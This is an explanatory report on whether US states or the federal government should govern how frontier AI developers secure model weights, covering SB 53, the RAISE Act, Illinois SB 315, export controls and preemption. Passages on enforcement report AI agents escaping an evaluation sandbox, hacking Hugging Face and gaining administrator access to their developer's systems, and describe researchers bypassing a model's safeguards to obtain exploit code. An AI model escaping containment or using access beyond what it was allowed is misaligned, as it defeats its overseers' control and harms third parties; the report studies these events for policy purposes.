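# State versus federal authority over frontier AI security in the United States

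## What do current laws require of companies that hold frontier model weights?

Three states have laws on how developers of the most advanced AI models protect those models from theft. California passed the first in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar statutes. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Federal officials, some of the companies and some members of Congress consider the security of these models a national matter and want federal law to override the state laws. The state rules are narrower than the dispute suggests.

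An AI model consists mostly of weights, and the file that stores them is what a thief would want. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines weights as numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the developer's knowledge. The developer can ban a user who misuses its website, but it can't cut off a thief who has the weights, and the thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

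A rival company that stole a model's weights would save years of spending. A foreign state might care more about what the model can do, such as hacking. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces Washington's sudden interest in the subject to April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with greater cyber abilities than any before it. Copies of a model inside the laboratory may also be more dangerous than the version on sale. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them while it trains and experiments.

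Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state statute, and Congress can decide how much room to leave the states. It can set a federal floor, which every company must meet and states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which states may not exceed. States can likewise override the laws of their own cities. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but does not itself apply where federal law preempts it.

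### California's move from protection to disclosure

California's first attempt was much stricter. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections in place before they began training a model. The protections would have had to suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", which are patient, well-funded hacking groups that often work for governments. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a theft of weights that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm had occurred yet.

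California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened, an unusual step for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and costliest models could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts any later fine-tuning towards it. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. Since investment is not revenue, a start-up with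 billions of dollars from investors but few customers could hold a very capable model without having to explain its security to the state.

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it handles the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Weight security is the seventh of ten subjects the framework must cover. The developer must describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The provision sets no minimum standard, requires no test and lists no controls. The law also doesn't define "unreleased." The word most naturally covers the weights of a model that customers can use over the internet but cannot download, though a company could argue that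 such a model has been released.

The clause has some force because the developer must also comply with the framework it has written. If a company publishes a promise to protect its weights with certain controls and then drops those controls, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to a materially false statement about compliance, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Because the state enforces a standard that the company sets for itself, a company that wants to limit its liability has a reason to promise little. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he says complies by publishing a barebones framework in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more under the statute.

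Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because a detailed public account of a company's defenses would help thieves. SB 53 lets developers redact their documents to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets or national security, provided that they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, defends the law's wider design. It argues that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own practices and gives public bodies the means to check them. For weight security, those means are limited. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted text only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

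### When a theft counts as an incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or not, to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. (The penalty clause names only large developers, so it is unclear what a small one risks by staying silent.)

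The definition of a critical safety incident limits reporting more than the deadlines do. It includes unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights only if it is of a kind "that results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights in March and runs them in its own data center, and the developer finds out in April. If nobody has died or been hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft. The 24-hour rule doesn't require a report either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. If the stolen model later injures someone, the duty arises only if the developer learns of the injury and connects it to the theft. The theft also falls outside the statute's other kinds of incident, which are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and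 a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

This condition on reporting thefts of weights was a late addition. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer written around the time of the law's passage, attributes the words about death or bodily injury to the bill's newest amendments, and a later California Assembly analysis includes them. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also covers thefts of weights that cause damage to or loss of property. That definition identifies which employees the law protects, namely those whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen what the company must report. A developer could still bind itself to report a theft that causes no death or injury by promising to do so in its framework, and breaking that promise would then be a violation.

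SB 53 allows federal incident-reporting requirements to substitute for California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements, and California will treat it as compliant. If the developer fails to meet them, it also violates California law. The arrangement covers only incident reports, so a developer that used it would still have to publish its framework and describe how it secures its weights.

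### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same requirement to publish a framework that covers weight security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws with a federal proposal and finds that all of them require actual harm, such as death, bodily injury or property loss, before an event becomes a critical safety incident. On that reading, a developer would not have to report a foreign intelligence service's secret copying of its weights in New York or Illinois either, if the copying caused no such harm. If property loss is enough under either statute, the developer would have to decide whether copied weights that it still possesses are "lost". The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, defines a reportable theft differently.

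The two later laws are mostly stricter than California's where they differ. Both give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, and both allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both also require large developers to keep current ownership filings with a state agency, so the state at least knows who controls the company holding the weights. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules under the RAISE Act and could in principle use it to ask for more than a cursory paragraph on security. Bullock doubts, though, that a New York financial regulator can supervise California software companies very rigorously.

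Illinois's SB 315 adds the outside audit that California dropped. An auditor with access to the company could check whether the controls in its published framework exist, which readers of the framework cannot do. The quality of that check is uncertain. The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and auditors with "demonstrated competence", but AI security auditing is so new that it has few accepted standards, and the act gives no agency explicit power to write them. The company also picks and pays its auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thinks the act is well drafted and mainly blames a state government's limited capacity to run a technical program for companies based elsewhere.

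Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and as amended, it takes effect on January 1, 2027. SB 315 was still awaiting signature in June 2026. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted both, along with California's law, as enacted. Only California's has a record to examine.

### The federal rules that bind today

The federal government has regulated model weights directly only once, and briefly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that added model weights to the list of controlled technology for the first time. The rule required a license to send weights to most of the world if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its developer had not published the weights. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 the Commerce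 Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The license requirement would have covered only deliberate transfers by the owner of the weights, not theft.

The government still has general export powers, and on June 12, 2026 it used them to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its model Fable 5. Bullock writes that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He considers the legal basis improvised and possibly questionable. The order restricted who could use the model but did not change how the company protected the weights.

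Defense contracts come closer to a security standard. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which the president signed in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires and to add those requirements to its procurement rules. The framework must cover theft, among other risks. The government, rather than the company, would decide what counts as adequate protection. But contractors have no obligations under the section until the requirements are in their contracts, and it does not cover developers that sell nothing to the military. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

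Trade-secret law applies to everyone, but it targets the thief and does not require companies to secure their weights or report a theft. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can face up to 15 years in prison, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue. Weights that a company keeps to itself should qualify as trade secrets if the company has taken "reasonable measures" to keep them secret, so a careless company may lose this protection. Neither statute is of much use against a thief who stays abroad.

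Outside defense work, then, no federal rule obliges a developer to lock up its weights to any particular standard.

### Enforcement so far

Fortune (2026) reported that the first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman had called it the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's own framework. OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance and described the relevant passage of the framework as ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that passage itself, which illustrates the weakness of holding a company to a standard it writes. The state's justice department would not confirm or deny to Fortune that it was investigating.

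In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho, and Wiener said that Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower law over SB 1047. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

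Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The caption of his complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the California Attorney General's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes it as deliberately broad. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits.

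The older laws also offer remedies beyond fines, which are the only penalty under SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits. Fines under the older laws are far smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The total could still be large, since the complaint alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, of which the company had publicly disclosed 27. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

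The suit is mainly about models escaping rather than being stolen, but one allegation is relevant to the security of the weights. Swarms of experimental agents allegedly compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. If that is right, software running inside the company got past the kind of controls meant to stop an insider from copying a model.

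Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other organizations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups could not have sought SB 53's penalties, which only the attorney general can recover.

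## Is the security of frontier models a matter for Washington rather than the states?

These laws and lawsuits all rest on state authority, and the objection to that authority predates them all. In August 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) asked the state to leave frontier models to the federal government. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener that the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies have the expertise to manage risks such as biological and nuclear weapons. He argued that states would dilute the small pool of experts if they hired from it too. He added that decisions about how openly to release models overlap with export controls and investment rules, which federal authorities manage best. Kwon left matters such as hiring bias, deepfakes and data centers to the states.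 He did not mention the theft of model weights, which SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against.

Two California Democrats in Congress had made a similar case two days earlier. In a letter to the speaker of the state assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) recalled that they had defended California's privacy laws and clean-air exemptions against federal preemption, but wrote that here the federal interest was substantial and the state should defer. They argued that if California restricted the open release of a model, someone could release it from another state and Californians could still download it, and that only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. In most of the letter, however, they argued that the science of AI safety was too immature for a restrictive law. They welcomed SB 1047's public reporting and whistleblower provisions, which resemble those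 California later enacted in SB 53. Their letter is therefore much better evidence against SB 1047 than against SB 53.

The White House made the broadest claim for federal authority in March 2026, when it asked Congress in its *National Policy Framework* (2026) to bar states from regulating AI development. It called development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that also bears on foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. A rule about how a laboratory guards unreleased weights would presumably count as regulating development, so states could not impose one.

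### What the federal arguments support

These statements combine several arguments that don't all support the same conclusion. One is that the most capable thieves are foreign intelligence services, and state governments have no spy agencies, diplomats or means of retaliation. That is a good reason for federal agencies to help companies defend themselves, but it is no reason to stop California from asking a company how it controls access to its own servers.

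Secrecy is a more serious difficulty for the states. Washington classifies much of what it knows about foreign hackers, and a state official without a security clearance can't judge whether a developer's defenses are adequate against a particular foreign intelligence service. A state that tried to write technical standards for weight security would lack much of the information it needed. But SB 53 leaves the choice of defenses to the developer, and federal agencies can brief the developer directly. Secrecy is therefore a reason to make technical standards federal, but not much of a reason to abolish a state duty to disclose.

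Export control really is exclusive to Washington. It governs who may receive weights, however, and leaves open how well their owner protects them.

The argument about cost is different, because it can only be answered by reducing the number of rulebooks. If fifty are too many, Congress has to exclude the states or at least limit them. The cost depends on how far the rules diverge. At present, three states ask for nearly the same description of weight security, and a company could write one framework for all of them and meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. The cost would be much higher if one state required developers to keep weights on isolated machines while another required remote access for auditors. Reporting to several states also creates a security risk that neither of the 2024 letters mentions, because each state office that receives a theft report is another place where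 a spy could read it. Kwon's point about scarce experts would also favor excluding the states, but mainly if they began hiring people to judge security plans, which current laws hardly require.

Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, offers a more developed argument, based on federal capacity. He argues that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, perhaps within two, and that if it does, the government may have to intervene far more heavily than it does now. That work would almost certainly fall to the federal government, which has orders of magnitude more expertise and resources than any state and is, constitutionally and practically, the only body that can realistically be entrusted with complex, high-stakes security projects. Because no government can build the necessary competence in days or even months, he concludes that Congress should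 start now.

The comparison of capacities is the step most open to dispute, because an agency's resources are of little use if its leaders don't want to use them. Bullock admits that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would do much of the work, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. Even if every step holds, the argument supports building federal capacity but doesn't require the states to stop, and Bullock opposes sweeping preemption. The White House comes close to the reverse position. It would bar the states from regulating AI development and asks Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, although it wants national security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand frontier models.

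### The case for the states

The states' main answer is that Congress has not acted. After Lofgren objected to SB 1047 in a letter, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". California had legislated on privacy, social media and net neutrality in the meantime. After Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren again said that the issue belonged at the federal level, and that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). More than two years later, Congress still hasn't passed a frontier safety law, while California enacted SB 53 within about a year of the veto.

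Federal inaction justifies a state law only while the inaction lasts, and some defenders of the states accept this. Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of a bill to protect state AI laws, said that states must keep their powers "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that meaningful oversight of AI in matters of national security "involves joint work with the federal government". If Washington adopts standards that match or exceed SB 53's protections, he wants California's legislature to align state law with them so that companies don't face duplicate or conflicting duties. He did not offer to defer to a weaker federal standard.

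California can enforce AI rules more easily than other states because so many AI companies are based there. The state is home to 32 of the world's top 50, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). State officials can question executives, serve subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers locally. Wiener pointed out that SB 1047's duties applied to anyone doing business in California, so a developer couldn't escape them by training its model elsewhere. But this reach also gives supporters of federal authority grounds to object, since one state's legislature would in effect be setting rules for most of a national industry.

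In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to bar states from regulating AI and called for federal and state governments to work together. The risks cited as examples in a summary by their national association, NAAG (2025), include scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with children and older people. These are ordinary consumer-protection concerns, and the White House says it would preserve general state laws on many of them. The letter is good evidence that states oppose a blanket ban, but it adds little to the argument that states should oversee defenses against foreign spies.

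Some companies want both levels of government involved. When Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark praised California's framework and called federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations", The Hill reported. Such standards could limit what states can require, or set a minimum that made additional state rules seem unnecessary.

### The Fable 5 order

The export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 is a practical test of the case for federal authority. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities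 and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a license to export or transfer either model to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

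The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It later tested this and found that every model it tried, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

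Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Commerce relied on. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which officials call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately and without public comment. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

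The weakest part of the legal case was the claim that using a model over the internet is an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one, and in January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights and so probably receives no controlled technology, while giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights probably does count as a release of technology. Rozenshtein likewise considers weights the clearest fit for export law, but he notes that a control limited to weights would mostly affect foreign staff at the laboratories. It might reduce the risk of an insider copying the model, but it could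 also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some of its trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models. He wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government early access to important new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for testing. None of its published commitments mentions weights, though it did promise to work towards a voluntary industry security standard that could cover them. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order but dropped the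 case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note from the customer's law firm. The suit therefore did not settle whether the order was lawful.

Critics call the episode improvised because Commerce had published no criteria and gave no notice. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that ten days earlier the president had signed an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing for frontier models, and that the government took no action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 although the same technique worked on it. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* offers a reasonable defense of the government, arguing that if officials believed a bypass could put cyber capabilities in foreign hands, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical facts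 later. That can justify the letter's speed, but it doesn't explain why the government had no agreed way to measure a bypass or decide when the danger had passed.

The order supports Bullock's point that federal competence takes time to build. The federal government could cut off foreign access to a model within hours, which no state could have done, but it had to work out the terms for restoring access afterwards. The order does not support excluding the states, since SB 53 was in force the whole time and did not impede the order.

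### What the Constitution leaves open

If the Constitution already reserved the security of frontier models for the federal government, Congress wouldn't need to preempt state laws on it. The argument that the Constitution does this usually begins with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress hasn't legislated.

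In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California law that banned the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that this alone made it invalid. All nine justices rejected that argument, because the law treated farmers inside and outside California alike. Five justices also rejected the producers' fallback claim that the burden on trade clearly outweighed the local benefits, but they disagreed about why. Most of the Court kept that balancing test for future cases.

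Under *Ross*, a challenge to SB 53's security provisions looks difficult. The law treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike, and describing security measures is a small burden compared with rebuilding barns, which the law in *Ross* required of some pork producers. The argument that AI development is "inherently interstate" isn't enough, because the pork market is interstate too. A developer with no business in California would have a better case, because the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate outsiders with no connection to the state, but the leading developers all have customers there.

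The federal side has a closer precedent in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their families. President Clinton had reached an agreement with Germany that favored settling their insurance claims voluntarily through an international commission. The Court held, five to four, that California's law interfered with that policy, although neither a statute nor the agreement expressly overrode state law.

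*Garamendi* resembles the dispute over SB 53, in which California again requires disclosure while a president prefers voluntary cooperation, but it depended on agreements with foreign governments. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court described *Garamendi* and related cases as covering a narrow set of circumstances, in which presidents settle civil claims involving foreign governments or nationals. A president's preference for voluntary dealings between American companies and American agencies does not closely resemble those settlements. The federal argument would be considerably stronger if the United States made an agreement with other countries about securing frontier models. For now, neither doctrine clearly displaces the state laws, and the decision rests with Congress.

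### Nuclear reactors and chemical plants

Congress has faced the same choice over other dangerous technologies, and it made nuclear safety a federal responsibility. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from limited powers expressly ceded to the states. California had halted new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Court said that a halt based on safety would be invalid, but it upheld the law because California's stated concern was economic, namely that reactors might become unreliable and expensive without a disposal method.

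A state law about guarding weights could hardly claim such a reason, so a similar federal statute would probably displace it. But the states lost authority over reactor safety to a federal commission that licenses every reactor, inspects it and tests its guards with mock attacks. No federal agency does anything comparable for model weights. Nuclear preemption was also never total, since a year after the California case the Court held in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) that federal law did not stop a jury from awarding damages under state law for contamination from a nuclear plant.

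By contrast, Congress let states regulate the security of chemical plants, even though the concern there was terrorism. In 2006 it gave the Department of Homeland Security power to set security standards for high-risk plants, without saying what would happen to state rules. The department claimed that its standards could override them. New Jersey, which had its own rules, objected, and in 2007 Congress allowed states to set stricter rules unless these actually conflicted with the federal law. The department also created a category of protected information about plants' weaknesses, which state officials could see if they needed it for their work.

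This is the closer precedent for weight security, since each plant wrote its own security plan within broad federal standards, much as a frontier developer writes its own framework. But an attack on a chemical plant mostly harms its neighbors, which gives the state a special interest in preventing it. Stolen weights could harm people anywhere, so someone in Ohio has as much at stake in a San Francisco laboratory's security as someone in California. That is a strong argument for a national minimum, because Ohioans can't rely on California to protect them, but a poor one for forbidding California from requiring more.

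Congress let the federal program for chemical plants expire in July 2023. The program had never barred states from setting their own rules for the plants, so those rules stayed in force.

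## What have Congress and the White House done to stop state AI laws?

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried twice to bar states from regulating AI and failed both times. President Trump then issued an executive order. None of these actions has displaced a state rule on securing model weights, though the first attempt in Congress could have blocked such rules before any took effect.

### The 2025 moratorium

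House Republicans first tried to block state AI laws through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by a single vote on May 22, 2025. The provision would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems that had entered interstate commerce. Tene wrote in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that it would have stopped more than 1,000 pending state bills.

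California had not yet passed SB 53, but the moratorium would probably have made its weight-security clause unenforceable for a decade. The House text exempted laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI, general laws that treated AI like other technology, and provisions with criminal penalties. SB 53 fits none of these exceptions, because it applies only to AI developers and punishes violations with civil fines. The text also barred states from imposing documentation requirements specifically on AI, and SB 53's frontier AI framework is a form of documentation. California might have argued that an unreleased model had not yet "entered into interstate commerce", but a developer would have answered that it was building the model for a national market.

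The moratorium would not have replaced state laws with a federal security rule. It contained no standard for protecting model weights and did not direct any agency to write one. Nine days before the House vote, the Commerce Department had also abandoned the Biden administration's export rule on weights.

The Senate version made the ban a condition of federal funding. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new broadband and AI money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, restructured the ban this way because Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on taxes or spending. If only the new money was at stake, California could have kept a rule on weight security by giving up its share. Opponents such as Senator Maria Cantwell,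 a Democrat from Washington, feared that the wording also put the existing $42.45 billion broadband program at risk, which would have made refusal much more expensive.

The ban was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology advisers, also supported it. The Senate's Democrats, 40 attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and a few Republican senators opposed it.

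On June 29, Cruz reached a compromise with one of those Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They cut the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as the laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. They did not exempt laws on frontier AI safety, so a state that took the money would still have had to stop enforcing a rule on securing model weights.

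The deal lasted about a day before Blackburn decided that its wording still left children and artists exposed. She became a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the whole provision, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 at around 4:30 a.m. on July 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the ban. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

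### How much the vote tells us about frontier security

The margin overstates the opposition to the provision. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his compromise collapsed, and some of the other 98 senators would presumably have accepted the five-year version if Blackburn had kept supporting it.

The opponents' public reasons were mostly unrelated to model theft. The Republican dissenters said the ban would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Ed Markey, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, said Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires, CNN (2025) reported.

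A few people outside the Senate raised the dangers of advanced models. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly. He proposed a federal transparency standard for frontier developers, and warned that a moratorium without one would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the provision, later opposed it because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

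The vote is therefore good evidence that Congress would not remove nearly all state AI laws without replacing them, but poor evidence of how it would treat a narrower bill. A bill that overrode only the rules for frontier developers, and left child safety, deepfakes and artists' rights to the states, would give many of the 2025 opponents what they had asked for.

### The defense bill

Trump revived the idea in November 2025, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes. House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year and often uses to carry unrelated measures. The 36 attorneys general sent their letter opposing a federal ban during this fight. Several Republicans also objected, and in early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the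 right place for preemption.

The leaders had not published a text, so it isn't clear how the provision would have affected a state rule on the security of model weights. The defense act that Congress did pass addresses model theft in Section 1513, on the security of military AI, but doesn't change the states' authority over model theft.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order can override state law only where it rests on power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and no statute gives him a general power to void state AI laws. A developer that California sued under SB 53 could not use the order as a defense. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally and former adviser, told Axios, in *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the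 president about preemption.

The president can direct federal agencies, and the order gives them several tasks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. Judges would still have to agree, and the commerce argument against SB 53 looks difficult after *Ross*, the pork case.

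The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list must identify laws that require models to alter their truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, including the First Amendment. An official who wanted to list SB 53 would probably cite the disclosure criterion, because the law requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents but doesn't regulate what a model tells its users.

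States on the list would lose access to federal broadband money left over for purposes other than building networks. Agencies must also consider whether they can withhold other discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws unless those states sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while they receive the money. Such an agreement could suspend SB 53's security clause without a court ruling or an act of Congress, but only if California signed it.

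The order gives the task most relevant to weight security to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the FCC's chairman must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could replace the frameworks and incident reports that the three states require. But the order doesn't direct the FCC to cover the security of weights. Congress has also never expressly given the commission authority over AI models, and a rule that exceeded the commission's powers would not preempt state law.

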